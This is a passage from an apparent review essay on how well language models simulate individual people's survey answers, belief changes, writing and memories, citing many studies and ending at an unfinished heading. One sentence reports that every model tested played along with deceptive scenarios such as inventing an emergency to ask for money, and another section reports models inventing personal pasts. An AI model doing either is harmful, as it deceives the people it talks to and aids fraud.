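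Kinzinger and Hartmann found that personal information contributed much more. They simulated 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel and tested the simulations on 183 held-out questions. On a measure that gives credit for near misses, the open model Qwen 3 scored about 65 per cent with no personal information and 76.2 per cent with the full record. The average correlation across people rose from 0.265 with basic demographics to 0.504 with the full record, and to 0.590 when the model reasoned before answering. Peng and colleagues used nearly the same correlation measure, and the result here is more than twice as high as theirs.

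The choice of held-out questions is part of the explanation. The team drew them at random from the same survey that supplied the source material, so the record contained closely related questions for each one. Many also concerned facts: about 22 per cent dealt with migration and integration, 16 per cent with housing and 15 per cent with employment, while fewer than 4 per cent dealt with attitudes, values and personality. A record showing that someone rents a flat helps a lot in predicting their other answers about housing, but much less in predicting whether they would share an article.

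The table shows these results alongside the American ones. In the Stanford row, the full material is the person's interview together with their other survey answers. The rows use different measures, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Study | No personal information | Demographics or background | Full material |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Columbia studies, GPT-4.1 | 73.4 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| Dutch panel, GPT-5.4 | 47.8 | 50.7 | 53.1 |
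| German panel, Qwen 3 | about 65 | 70.6 | 76.2 |
| Stanford study, Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.3 (most common answer) | 60.4 | 72.8 |

### The Stanford reply

In the 2026 revision of their study, Park and colleagues applied the Columbia tests to their own simulations. They ran Claude Opus 5.5 with no personal information to get a generic simulation, and used 200 participants for the comparison. Demographic simulations agreed with the generic simulation on 75 per cent of answers and with the person on only 61 per cent, as Peng and colleagues would expect. Simulations that combined the interview with survey answers agreed with the generic simulation on 64 per cent and with the person on 73 per cent.

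The team also found that when a simulation departed from the generic answer, the combined simulations matched the person 67 per cent of the time. This is better evidence than the overall distances because it shows that the departures were mostly in the right direction.

The reply is less conclusive on stereotyping. Combined simulations agreed with the person slightly more often than with the demographic simulation, 73 per cent against 69. Simulations with only the interview, or only the survey answers, still agreed with the demographic simulation more often than with the person, 72 per cent against 69. But when an answer from any of the three kinds of simulation differed from the demographic answer, it matched the person's 59 to 64 per cent of the time, while the demographic answer did so about a quarter of the time.

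In the Stanford results, the combined material shrank the accuracy gap between education groups from 6.9 to 2.7 percentage points, and the gap between income groups from 3.7 to 2.6. The least accurate simulations were of people who had not finished high school and people with household incomes under $10,000. These groups also changed their own answers most over two weeks, so some of the apparent bias in the model may be due to their inconsistency. Political moderates were among the hardest people to simulate with the combined material but among the easiest in the Columbia studies, possibly because the Columbia measure gives credit for near misses, which favours people who answer near the middle of a scale.

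In the economic games, the combined simulations were as biased towards choices that maximise earnings as the demographic ones, despite the richer material. On the political questions, neither type leaned noticeably to the left or right.

### Why the two teams' results differ

The choice of measure exaggerates the contrast but cannot fully explain it. Peng and colleagues point out that the Stanford team had computed its correlations across questions rather than across people. But the revised Stanford study reports a correlation of 0.64 for ordered survey questions, which does test whether simulations capture differences between people. The method used to calculate it tends to give higher figures than an ordinary correlation, but hardly enough to turn 0.2 into 0.64. The German result was also high on a measure similar to Columbia's.

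Differences between models probably explain only a little. Given the combined Stanford material and no fine-tuning, the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B matched 69.0 per cent of answers, compared with 72.8 for Claude Opus 5.5, and both were far above the common-answer baseline. Switching models also didn't fix the simulations in the Columbia studies. But none of the alternatives tested was Claude Opus 5.5, so a newer model might still do better with the same records.

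The advantage doesn't seem to come from interviews as such, either. In the Stanford study, survey answers alone worked about as well as interviews alone (69.3 and 69.4 per cent). The survey answers may have helped because some were closely related to the answers being predicted. For example, when a simulation had to predict someone's view of sex before marriage, the team withheld that answer but left in the person's view of sex between teenagers of 14 to 16. The Columbia simulations rarely had such a closely related answer to work from, because the new studies came after the record and covered different topics.

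The best evidence that the benefit of knowing the person depends on the questions comes from the Stanford economic games. Richer material helped on the social survey but not on the games, although the people, the model and the source material were the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, combined simulations of the games had a mean error of 0.29, against 0.27 for demographic simulations and 0.28 for predicting the average choice. In Twin-2K-500, by contrast, the simulations succeeded on the policy questions but otherwise recovered very little.

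These comparisons do not show how much accuracy depends on a question's subject and how much on its closeness to the source material. Religion and politics may be easier to predict because people's views on them are consistent with one another, or because surveys and interviews ask about them so often. Subject alone does not reliably predict accuracy, since the Twin-2K-500 simulations did relatively well on support for policies, while simulations of the same panel did relatively badly on politics in the new studies. Asking about one subject with and without related answers in the record would help separate the two effects.

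Participants also answered the new Columbia questions only once, so Ahn and colleagues had to assume that those answers were as stable as the ones in Twin-2K-500. People may have less settled reactions to an unfamiliar article than to a familiar policy. If so, the ceiling on accuracy would be lower, and a correlation of 0.197 would fall less far short of it. Asking the Columbia questions twice would show how stable the answers are. Asking the Stanford participants the same questions, and running one model on both kinds of source material, would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the questions.

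## Can a simulation tell what a person would believe in a situation never discussed?

Suppose Dorothy's city proposes to allow taller apartment buildings on streets of single-family houses. Dorothy and her neighbour Carlos both rate their support at 3 out of 10. Dorothy expects developers to build expensive apartments and push up rents, which would affect her daughter, who rents nearby. Carlos worries about traffic and parking. Then they learn that rents fell by 15 per cent in a similar city that made the change. Dorothy raises her rating to 7, but Carlos stays at 3 because his street would be just as crowded.

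A simulation that answered 3 for each of them before the news got both ratings right, but the ratings alone don't show that their opinions would diverge. Dorothy has reasons for her belief, it fits with her other beliefs (about developers, for instance), and some discoveries would lead her to give it up. Her rating leaves all this out. Someone who only wants her current rating can ignore the omission, but what she would think in new circumstances depends on the missing information.

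### Testing reasons and changes of mind

*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tests cases like this one. The researchers recruited more than 120 people online and kept the 54 whose responses were complete enough to use. The topics were taller housing, universal healthcare and public surveillance cameras. In a questionnaire, participants first rated their support from 1 to 10, then rated from 1 to 5 how much each reason on a fixed list, such as affordability or parking, mattered to them. Next they imagined changed circumstances, such as rents falling by 10 to 15 per cent after a city allowed more flats, or universal healthcare saving their household $3,000 a year. For each change, they rated their support and some of the reasons again.

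A chatbot then interviewed them and encouraged them to think aloud. It kept a running map of the causes and effects each person mentioned and used the map to choose follow-up questions, such as whether privacy made the person more or less favourable to cameras, and by how much. An interview usually produced 8 to 20 questions and answers.

The team made two tests from this material. The first has 356 items about current beliefs, such as whether the person thinks that more reliable technology would raise or lower support for cameras. The correct answers come from parts of the interview that the team withheld from the model. The second has 1,386 items about the person's ratings in the changed circumstances.

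| Percentage correct | Current beliefs | Changed circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 51.9 | 43.1 |
| Most common answer | 65.8 | 58.2 |
| Best simulation | 77.6 | 68.6 |
| Same people two weeks later | 84.8 | 85.7 |

The best simulation covers 62 per cent of the distance from the common-answer baseline to retest agreement on current beliefs and 38 per cent in changed circumstances, though the second figure is uncertain. The paper reports a larger average error for the common-answer baseline than for random guessing, which is hard to reconcile with the baseline's higher accuracy. The retest figures come from only 13 people. Still, the gap between simulations and people in changed circumstances is too wide for the small sample to explain, but on current beliefs the margins of error overlap.

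The 68.6 per cent also reflects lenient scoring, which counts a prediction as correct if it falls within one point on the five-point scale or two points on the ten-point scale. A prediction of 3 out of 5 is therefore correct for three of the five possible answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model with that score, matched the exact rating 27 per cent of the time, and no model did better than 36 per cent. Converted to a five-point scale, the simulations' average error was at least 1.17 points, while people differed from their own earlier answers by 0.68 points.

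All the simulations were worse at predicting people's reasons than their support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was off by 0.95 points on support and by 1.24 on how much each reason mattered. So a simulation could estimate Dorothy's level of support closely and still wrongly give parking as her main worry.

### Whether she would change, and which way

In 49 per cent of cases on healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a person's rating would change. When the rating did change, it got the direction right 89 per cent of the time. The corresponding figures for participants answering again themselves were 80 per cent, with a margin of error of nearly 20 points either way, and 97 per cent. According to Li and colleagues, the simulations' usual mistake was to predict no change when the person's rating had changed.

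The 89 per cent is less impressive than it looks because it covers only cases in which both the person's and the simulation's answers changed, and in many scenarios the direction is easy to guess. For example, few people whose support changes when they learn they would save $3,000 a year will support the plan less. On a score that combines the two steps, GPT-4o got 76 per cent with only demographic facts and 82 per cent when the interview was added, so most of its success required no knowledge of the individual beyond demographics.

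Whether $3,000 is enough to persuade Dorothy is much more personal. An interview can easily reveal that she cares about costs, but it is less likely to reveal how large a saving would outweigh her fear of longer waits, unless the interviewer happens to ask.

### How far an interview reaches

GPT-4o predicted 39.8 per cent of the ratings in changed circumstances with demographic facts alone, and 63.1 per cent with the participant's interview. When the team gave it another participant's interview on the same subject, it predicted 39.3 per cent, so the gain came from having the right person's words.

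Longer interviews did not reliably improve accuracy further. Going from five exchanges to the full interview raised accuracy on current beliefs by about 5 points, an uncertain gain, and changed accuracy on the new circumstances by less than 1 point. In a smaller experiment on the camera questions, the team kept the first seven exchanges and replaced the rest with questions and answers about the weather. Accuracy held up, but it dropped sharply when they removed the first seven exchanges and kept the rest. People seem to state their main concerns early and then mostly elaborate on them.

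The most telling result for situations never discussed comes from a test in which the team gave GPT-4o a person's interview about one subject and asked it about another. It predicted 44.6 per cent of the ratings in changed circumstances, not much better than with no interview. For current beliefs, the interview made almost no difference (58.6 per cent with it and 58.5 without). Similarly, richer interviews did not help the Stanford simulations predict how people would play economic games that the interviews had not covered.

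Li and colleagues conclude that the models match a question to related remarks on the same subject, and do not learn a way of reasoning that the person would apply elsewhere. That may be right, but the explanation may instead be that an interview about cameras contains little information about housing. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) recounts the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 argument that most people's political beliefs are only loosely connected, and that tight connections are found mostly among the politically engaged. One HugAgent participant said of housing, "less government involvement, the better", but was happy for the police to use cameras, which no model could have safely inferred from the view on housing.

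Models tend to make people seem more consistent than they are. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found that simulated answers resembled the output of a consistent rule applied to a few cues, and that they corresponded only weakly to the individuals being simulated. For example, the simulations in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) exaggerated the link between believing misinformation and sharing it. Real people also share things they don't fully believe, for social or emotional reasons. A simulation that makes Dorothy more coherent than she is may describe her outlook convincingly and still be wrong about what she thinks.

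### Hearing from other people

Participants in HugAgent had to accept a new fact, whereas in ordinary life people more often hear an argument they can dismiss. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Each participant read three Reddit comments on each subject, gave their view again on a five-point scale, and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six models then simulated each participant, using demographic facts, the results of a short personality test, the person's familiarity with the subject and their real starting view.

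The simulated final views were off by 0.64 to 0.90 points on average, and five of the six models showed no clear lean in either direction. But the simulations changed their views more often than the people did, and by smaller amounts. Their rankings of the comments were almost unrelated to the rankings by the people they simulated. When the models also had to guess the starting view, all six made systematic errors. Much of their apparent accuracy therefore depended on being given the person's starting view, which already predicts the final view well when most people don't change their minds.

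In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) report a similar result. In their study, 341 people rated statements about immigration or oil and fuel, saw other participants' ratings, and could then revise their own. Most of the 12 models shifted towards other participants' ratings more readily than the people did. How much a simulation shifted was only weakly correlated with how much the person it simulated shifted.

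Both studies used thin source material, so they don't show how a simulation built from a two-hour interview would respond to an argument. Their results also seem to contradict those of HugAgent, where the simulations changed too little. One explanation, which none of the three teams tested, is that models produce a moderate amount of change regardless of the cause. That would be too little when a new fact removes someone's main objection, and too much when a stranger online disagrees with them.

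The wording of statements changed how much comments affected the simulations' answers, but made little difference for real people. Pohl and colleagues showed half the participants each statement in a positive form and half in a negative form. After reading the comments, people became less favourable to basic income by similar amounts under both wordings (0.43 and 0.36 points). In simulations by Gemini 3 Flash, support fell by 0.54 points if the statement favoured basic income and by only 0.05 if it opposed it.

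### When there is no settled view

Perhaps Dorothy had no opinion about falling rents until somebody asked. People often work out an answer on the spot, and small things like wording can change it. In the UK study, participants initially reported more support for penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs when the statement was worded favourably. If Dorothy came up with her answer on the spot, a simulation that gives a different one has arguably made no mistake, since she had no existing belief for it to match.

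Retest data can partly answer this objection. If people improvised each time, their answers would vary a good deal. In HugAgent, participants' ratings for changed circumstances agreed with their own ratings two weeks later 85.7 per cent of the time, about as often as their statements of current belief did (84.8 per cent). The scoring rules differ and the group was tiny, but these figures don't suggest that unsettled opinions caused the simulations' extra difficulty with changed circumstances. Where people do answer consistently, the objection does little to excuse a simulation's errors.

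Over a short gap, people may repeat their answers partly because they remember them. This may have happened in the control group of *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment on persuasion by chatbots, where opinions before and after correlated at 0.94. Even over a longer gap, the first question may have created the view. Dorothy might think about falling rents for the first time while filling in the questionnaire and form an opinion. She might still hold it two weeks later, but she did not have it when she gave the interview used to build her simulation. HugAgent cannot rule this out, because its participants answered the questionnaire before the chatbot interviewed them, so they had already thought about the scenarios.

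Repeating a question in the same words also can't show whether the answer depends on the wording. Dorothy might consistently support "more homes" and oppose "taller buildings", although both describe the same plan. Simulations can contradict themselves in this way more often than people do. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that one model, Scout, repeated its answers about 93 per cent of the time but contradicted itself on 21 per cent of paired personality statements with opposite meanings, compared with about 8 per cent for people.

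There can still be something for a simulation to match even if a person's answer varies. If Dorothy is torn between cheaper rents and a crowded street, she might say yes seven times in ten, and that tendency is a fact about her. A simulation that gave those odds would describe her better than one that always said yes. Testers can't check the odds against a single reply, but they can check across many people whether answers given a 70 per cent chance occur about 70 per cent of the time.

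Harry and Feng (2026) take the objection further in *Personas Are Not People*, arguing from personality research that people behave differently from one situation to the next. They also offer a proof, resting on two assumptions, that no fixed profile can reproduce the situation-specific part of a population's behaviour. This seems a stronger argument against lists of traits than against interviews. If Dorothy tells the interviewer that she favours new housing in general but would fight it on her own street, she has described how her view depends on the situation, and the prompt can include that. The argument still applies to situations that neither she nor the interviewer thought of.

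A better test would collect the source material first, then ask the person an unfamiliar question, and ask it again weeks later in different words. Peng and colleagues followed this order but asked their new questions only once, while HugAgent repeated its questions but reversed the order. Unless a test does both, a wrong prediction about a new situation could mean either that the simulation misrepresented Dorothy's belief or that she had not yet formed one.

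## How faithful is a simulation built from a person's writings?

A simulation can draw on a person's emails, posts, letters or books. Almost everyone has written something, while few people have sat through a two-hour interview or answered 500 survey questions. If the person is still alive, testers can ask both the person and the simulation a new question and compare the answers.

Suppose Dorothy has sent her local newspaper forty letters over 25 years, and her sister thousands of text messages. The letters cover only what annoyed her enough to write in, mostly late buses, so they make her seem angrier than she is. An interviewer would also have asked her about subjects that bore her. What she wrote depended on her reader too. She is polite about the mayor in the newspaper and rude about him to her sister, and it isn't obvious which is sincere. Her views also changed over time, as she opposed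 bus lanes in 1998 but wanted more of them in 2015. She has written nothing about most of the questions people might ask her simulation.

Writings also have advantages. Dorothy chose the subjects and the words herself, and an author who defends a view over several books gives reasons and answers objections that no survey would record. But adding older writings doesn't always help. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulated one volunteer from more than ten years of private messages. Adding older messages to the recent ones brought the wording of the replies closer to the volunteer's own, until the messages went back about eight years. After that, the similarity scores levelled off and dipped slightly, perhaps because the oldest messages reflected habits the volunteer had dropped.

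### Style, positions and judgment

A simulation of Dorothy may imitate her short sentences and sarcasm, repeat positions she has taken in print, or reach the conclusion she would reach on a question she has never written about. The last of these requires something like her judgment, and it matters most if the simulation is to serve as evidence, since anyone can look up her published positions.

Judgment is also the hardest of these to check, because a reader who can see Dorothy's style in every sentence can confirm the judgment only by asking her. In a reply about rent control, the model may have picked up the sarcasm from her letters about late buses and the opinion from its general assumptions about retired bus dispatchers. Someone who recognises the sarcasm will naturally take the opinion to be hers as well.

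An example from Guo and colleagues shows that a simulated reply can match a person's manner without matching their opinion. They asked the volunteer whether big or small cities appealed more, and the volunteer chose big cities. Judges then ranked this reply and five simulated ones by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. One simulated reply leaned towards big cities but added, in a balanced tone, that a quiet small town had its attractions. Another, from a model fine-tuned on the messages, called the question tough and chose neither. The reply with no preference ranked slightly higher, averaging 3.33 against 3.67, where 1 is best. Its casual manner made up for the missing opinion in this case, but the judges also considered substance, since the simulated reply they ranked best was both blunt and firmly against small cities.

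When the team asked what films the volunteer liked, one version of the simulation named mysteries and science fiction, another action and fantasy, and another mostly science fiction. All three answers are plausible, and their wording doesn't show which is right. Over the whole test, fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where style matters, while looking up relevant old messages and adding them to the prompt helped more with questions of opinion.

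### Asking the philosopher

The best-known test on a living author is *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3, now a very old model, on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher known for his work on consciousness and free will. According to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, Dennett appealed to them partly because, unlike Kant, he was alive and could say what he thought of the results.

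The team asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, gave the same questions to the model, and kept four of its answers to each without picking the best ones. Participants saw all five answers and tried to pick Dennett's, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The 25 experts on his work were right 51 per cent of the time, although the team had expected 80. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well, at 48 per cent. Another 98 people without this background, who only had to pick the answer written by a human philosopher, did little better than guessing. On two questions, about robots and free will, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

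These figures are out of date as a measure of what models can do, and a current model might well fool more of the experts. But they are still hard to interpret. An expert who picks a machine answer has mistaken its origin, but Dennett might still have agreed with it. Only he could judge that, and he told Vice that most of the machine's answers were pretty good and that he would put his name to a few of the best, but that some were nonsense or got his views plainly wrong.

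The test can also fail a simulation that would correctly inform anyone relying on it for the person's opinion. For example, an expert might recognise Dennett's own answer by a favourite turn of phrase, even though the model stated exactly the same position. A more direct test would have the person being simulated mark each generated answer as acceptable or not, without knowing which system produced it.

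### Friends as judges

When no expert has studied a person, friends can judge a simulation of them. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) simulated 12 people from their message histories. In three-minute text chats, 114 people who knew them talked either to the real person or to a simulation, and then decided which it was. Some chats began with a general topic, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and others with a personal one, such as a favourite holiday. The judges also rated how human their partner seemed, from 1 to 7.

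| Chat partner | Judged to be the real person | Rating, general topics | Rating, personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5% | 2.33 | 1.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 25% | 2.79 | 3.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 42% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| The same, with a memory of past messages | 44% | 3.19 | 4.17 |
| Real person | 71% | 4.39 | 5.05 |

Llama 3.1 8B did better than the two prompted models because fine-tuning taught it to text like the person, while they sounded too polished and too enthusiastic. It did so despite being a small model even at the time and far less capable in general than the other two, which also had access to the person's past messages. Giving Llama a memory made it more convincing on personal topics but, if anything, less convincing on general ones, partly because it forced remembered details into chats where they didn't belong.

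The judges also seem to have relied on texting habits. Those who often exchanged messages with the person were better at spotting the simulation, as were those with more experience of AI. Being a close friend or sibling did little to help judges who rarely texted the person, although a sibling presumably knows a lot about the person's opinions.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter comparison called the Personal Imitation Game. The judge chats with the real person and an impersonator at the same time, and has up to ten minutes to decide which is which. To see how well people do, ten groups of three friends first played without any AI. The judges found the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, which can't be distinguished from guessing. Those who chose wrongly were still 72 per cent confident on average.

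The team then simulated its lead author. The simulation drew on an archive of 434,085 messages, 39 per cent of them written by him, along with a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, the system retrieved 50 relevant passages from the archive and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. The judges were 20 of his friends, who had known him for six and a half years on average and didn't know an AI was playing.

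In ten rounds, the simulation and a friend both posed as the author, and the judges took the simulation for him in seven. In another 20 rounds, the simulation played against the author himself, and the judges correctly chose him in 13. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that neither result differs reliably from a coin toss. With only 20 rounds against the author, the true rate at which friends would recognise him could be from 43 to 82 per cent. The study therefore doesn't establish that the simulation imitates him better than his friends do, or that his friends can tell it from him.

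The interviews after the games are more informative. Friends noticed that the simulation used too many emojis and kept opening with the same greeting. One found it suspicious that the supposed author let an insult pass, because the real one "would've pushed back". Another said the real author would have been more proactive. These last two remarks are about his behavior, which the simulation imitated less well than his typing. This may be partly because the prompt told the model to stay on topic.

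The game offered few chances to test his opinions. Players discussed how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, stop a runaway train or defuse a bomb in a museum. The rules barred personal questions unrelated to the topic, so judges couldn't win by asking about private facts, such as what they gave him for his birthday. The topics required judgment on matters he had presumably never written about, but the team didn't check whether the simulation's plans for rescuing the elephant resembled his.

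### Finding the real reply

Testers don't need judges if they know what the person wrote next. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model that has read someone's earlier posts or messages can pick that person's reply from four options. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, choosing correctly 76.2 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. This is an average over three very different sets of material. The model scored 53.9 per cent on Chinese microblog users, 84.4 per cent on Telegram users and 90.2 per cent on characters from eight novels.

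The lowest of these scores, from the microblog set, is the best guide to how well a model recognises a real person, because the wrong options were other people's real replies to similar posts. In the other two sets, language models wrote the wrong options, so a model could gain points by noticing which reply looked machine-made. The model had also very probably seen the novels in training, since they came from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. People find the microblog task hard too. On a sample of 50 items, three human annotators averaged 64 per cent and GPT-5 scored 60, which suggests that about 15 past posts often don't contain enough information to identify someone.

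Models did worse when they had to write the reply themselves. GPT-5 had the best overall results, but its replies averaged only 2.13 out of 5 for similarity to what the person had written. GPT-5 also judged the replies, though its ratings agreed with human ratings nearly as well as the human raters agreed with one another. Across the tests, models were better at matching people's vocabulary and opinions than at matching their tone or recalling details about them.

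Language models only partly succeed at imitating even a person's style, and a resemblance that satisfies a reader may be shallow. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) reports a test that measured the distance between generated reviews and real ones by the imitated reviewer. For most models, the generated reviews were close enough to pass as the same author's in only 0 to 3 per cent of cases, and more elaborate prompts made little difference.

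### Authors who differ from most people

A questionnaire takes style out of the comparison, because the simulation only ticks boxes. Di Cursi and colleagues gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people, averaging 867 words each, and had them fill in a personality test as each person would. GPT-4's openness scores differed from people's real scores by an average of 0.50 points on a five-point scale. Drawing scores at random from the spread in a large reference population gave an error of 0.68, so the model seems to have learned something from the posts.

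But without the posts, its error was only 0.58. When the team divided people by their real scores, the error with the posts was about 0.2 for the most open quarter, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter, for whom the random draws were more accurate than the model. The median openness in the group was 4.25 out of 5, so a model that rates everyone as fairly open-minded will be close for most people and far off for the rest.

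When a few hundred words reveal little about someone, the model's guess near the average is defensible. It is likely to have the smallest error, and a careful psychologist might make the same guess. But the resulting simulation is least accurate for the most unusual people. That is a serious weakness in simulating authors, since many are worth reading because they disagree with almost everyone else.

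The posts were part of the difficulty, because GPT-4 filled in the test much more faithfully when Di Cursi and colleagues gave it the person's real trait scores instead. This was especially true for extraversion and neuroticism, and it held even for people at the extremes. The three small open models still had trouble at one end of the scale or the other. Simulations built from posts also had some success, most clearly GPT-4's on agreeableness. Longer texts didn't reliably reduce the error, though the team checked this on only a handful of people. Newer models may get more out of the same posts, but showing this would require accurate results for people in the top and bottom quarters of each trait.

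### What it proves to fool a friend

The result of an imitation test depends on who judges it. Guo and colleagues also showed the real and simulated replies to five strangers who had only a basic profile of the volunteer. The strangers preferred some of the simulated replies to the real ones, but the volunteer's friends chose the real replies most often.

Better judges make the test harder, but even a close friend can only say what seems likely. Suppose Dorothy, after decades of complaining about banks, votes for a banker as mayor because he promises to save her bus route. Her simulation predicts that she would never vote for him, and her sister finds this convincing. Both have extrapolated from the same complaints, so the sister's agreement is little evidence that the prediction is right. Shown both answers, the sister might well mistake the simulated one for the real one. People sometimes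 surprise their friends, and a test of plausibility penalizes a simulation that correctly predicts the surprise.

Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. If friends notice at once that something is off, the simulation has got at least the person's manner wrong. If they notice nothing, it has avoided obvious mistakes but may still give answers that the person would reject. A fraudster, however, only needs the simulation to be plausible. Shi and colleagues got every model they tested to play along with deceptive scenarios, such as inventing an emergency to ask for money. A high pass rate is therefore a good reason to be wary of messages that appear to come from Dorothy, but it is weak evidence that her simulation describes her views accurately.

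### When the model has already read the author

Simulations of famous authors are also harder to test. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) points out that every current language model has absorbed a version of the world's philosophical literature, including secondary works, popular articles and informal commentary. Testers can't remove a book from the model's training by leaving it out of the prompt. A question that seems new to them may already be answered in an old interview or a student's blog. If the simulation answers correctly, it may be reproducing that answer rather than inferring what the author would think.

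The model may also have learned other people's versions of the author's views. Critics often describe a position in terms its author would dispute, and a caricature may appear online more often than the original argument. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* can't separate the influence of Dennett's own writing from that of other people's accounts, because GPT-3 had been trained on text by and about him before the team fine-tuned it on his works.

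This matters when someone takes success with Dennett as a sign that the method would work for Dorothy. Nobody has written commentaries on her letters about the buses, so a simulation of her would be based on much less material. It doesn't matter to a reader who only wants a good summary of Dennett's philosophy, and the commentary may even help with that.

Testers can measure how much the writings improve the model's answers by first giving it only the author's name, then adding the writings. They can also ask about events that happened after the model's training ended, and get the author's answer privately before anyone publishes it. This second test works only while the author is alive.

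## Can a simulation report a person's memories?

Suppose a lawyer asks Dorothy's simulation what the branch manager told her about the refund in 2009. In her interview, Dorothy mentioned a quarrel about fees and a move to a credit union, but not her meeting with the manager. The simulation may still reply that the manager promised her the money within thirty days. Researchers often call such an answer a confabulation.

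### A borrowed word

In medicine, confabulation is a symptom of some kinds of brain damage and memory disorder, such as Korsakoff's syndrome. A patient who has spent three weeks in hospital may tell a doctor that he went to work yesterday and had lunch with his brother. He believes this, so he isn't lying. Some confabulations are memories of real events placed at the wrong time, so the lunch may have happened ten years ago.

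Renze (2026), in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, applies the term "confabulation" to language models because, like patients who confabulate, they fill gaps with fluent, confident invention. The comparison is limited because a model never lived through the events it describes, while a patient asked about yesterday did live through that day but failed to store or recall it correctly.

Language models sometimes invent a past for themselves. Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, gave a model messages in which a user described a personal experience and invited the model to share one of its own. It made one up in about 40 per cent of its turns, claiming, for example, a pet, a working-class childhood or a recent breakup. An instruction not to claim a past cut the rate from 39 to 1 per cent.

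That instruction would be useless for Dorothy's simulation, which is supposed to talk about her past. Dorothy went to the meeting and may remember it. But her memory never reached the model, so a false account from the simulation isn't a distorted version of what she remembers.

### Why the model answers anyway

The lawyer's question presupposes that there was a meeting and that the manager spoke at it. The transcript mentions neither, but the model still has to produce a likely continuation. In the interviews, memoirs and novels it learned from, someone asked about a meeting she attended usually describes it, often with exact words and small details. "The interview did not cover this" is a rare reply in such texts, because real people don't answer from transcripts of themselves.

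Later training can make a model more likely to admit ignorance, but a simulation of Dorothy that says "I don't remember" may be making a false claim about her, since she may remember the meeting. To answer accurately, the model has to step out of character and say that the source material contains nothing about the meeting.

Once the thirty days are in the text, the model continues from them. If the lawyer then asks when the money was due, the model will probably count thirty days from the meeting, so its answers will be consistent. The invented parts are also in the same voice as what Dorothy really told the interviewer, and nothing marks which is which.

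### An audit of one life

Heather Renze, a writer and early employee of the software company Evernote, measured how often this happened in a book about herself. In the summer of 2025 she used several OpenAI models to draft 366 first-person entries, one for each day of the year. Each entry told an anecdote from her life and drew a lesson from it. The models received a template, two example entries containing some personal facts, and a quotation for the day, but not her records. They therefore had much less information about her than a simulation built from a long interview would have.

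A year later, AI agents based on Claude compared the central scene of every entry with her records, which included two memoirs, a list of her anecdotes, and 353,000 words of her published writing and talks. The agents excluded the book and the chats that had produced it, because these would repeat any invented details. Renze personally settled four points that could not be settled from the records.

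| Rating | Meaning | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The records support the specific scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Weak | Real person or setting, unsupported scene | 227 | 62.0% |
| Unverified | Nothing in the records to tie the scene to | 108 | 29.5% |
| Contradicted | The records show that a claim is false | 19 | 5.2% |

Most of the verified scenes described facts about her career or stories she had told in public for years, such as joining Evernote as its eighth employee. The contradicted entries described children and ocean crossings she never had. She had survived a serious car accident as a teenager, and several entries described another one when she was an adult.

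In total, 96.7 per cent of the scenes failed verification, including 5.2 per cent that the records disproved. The other unverified scenes were not necessarily false, because people do not write down most of what happens to them. If Renze had told 366 true anecdotes from memory, many would have failed the same check, but the audit includes no such comparison.

Two more AI raters each checked 60 of the days. They agreed with the original ratings on whether a scene was verified in 95 and 98 per cent of cases, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost no scene is verified. On the full set of four ratings, they agreed in only 63 and 82 per cent of cases. They had the most trouble telling weak scenes from unverified ones. For example, one entry described Renze working 80-hour weeks at Evernote. She did work there, but the hours aren't in any record. The original rating was "unverified", while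 both later raters chose "weak". The share of scenes rated weak ranged from 43 to 82 per cent, depending on the rater.

No human rated the whole set, and Renze was the author, the subject and the judge of disputed points. The book also covers only one life, so its figures don't measure how often simulations in general invent scenes. The typical error, which is more instructive than the rate, is to put real employers and places into scenes that nobody can confirm.

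### Sorting a recollection

Anyone who has the source material can check a single reply in much the same way. Suppose Dorothy said in her interview that she moved her savings to a credit union in 2009 after a quarrel about fees, and that her husband died in 2006. The simulation gives the lawyer this reply: "I was furious about those fees. My husband waited in the car while the manager promised me a refund within thirty days. It never came, so I moved my savings to a credit union."

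| Claim | What the transcript contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| She moved her savings to a credit union | She said so | Documented |
| She was furious about the fees | She quarrelled over them and left the bank | Inferable |
| The manager promised a refund within thirty days | Nothing | Unverifiable |
| Her husband waited in the car | He had died three years earlier | Contradicted |

"Documented" means only that Dorothy said it, and she could have the year wrong. "Furious" is a reasonable inference, but some people quarrel calmly. The promise is the only claim the lawyer needs, and the transcript neither supports nor contradicts it. The mistake about her husband is a good reason to distrust the rest of the reply. If the simulation had left him out, the promise would look more convincing but would be no better supported.

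### Do records and instructions prevent invention?

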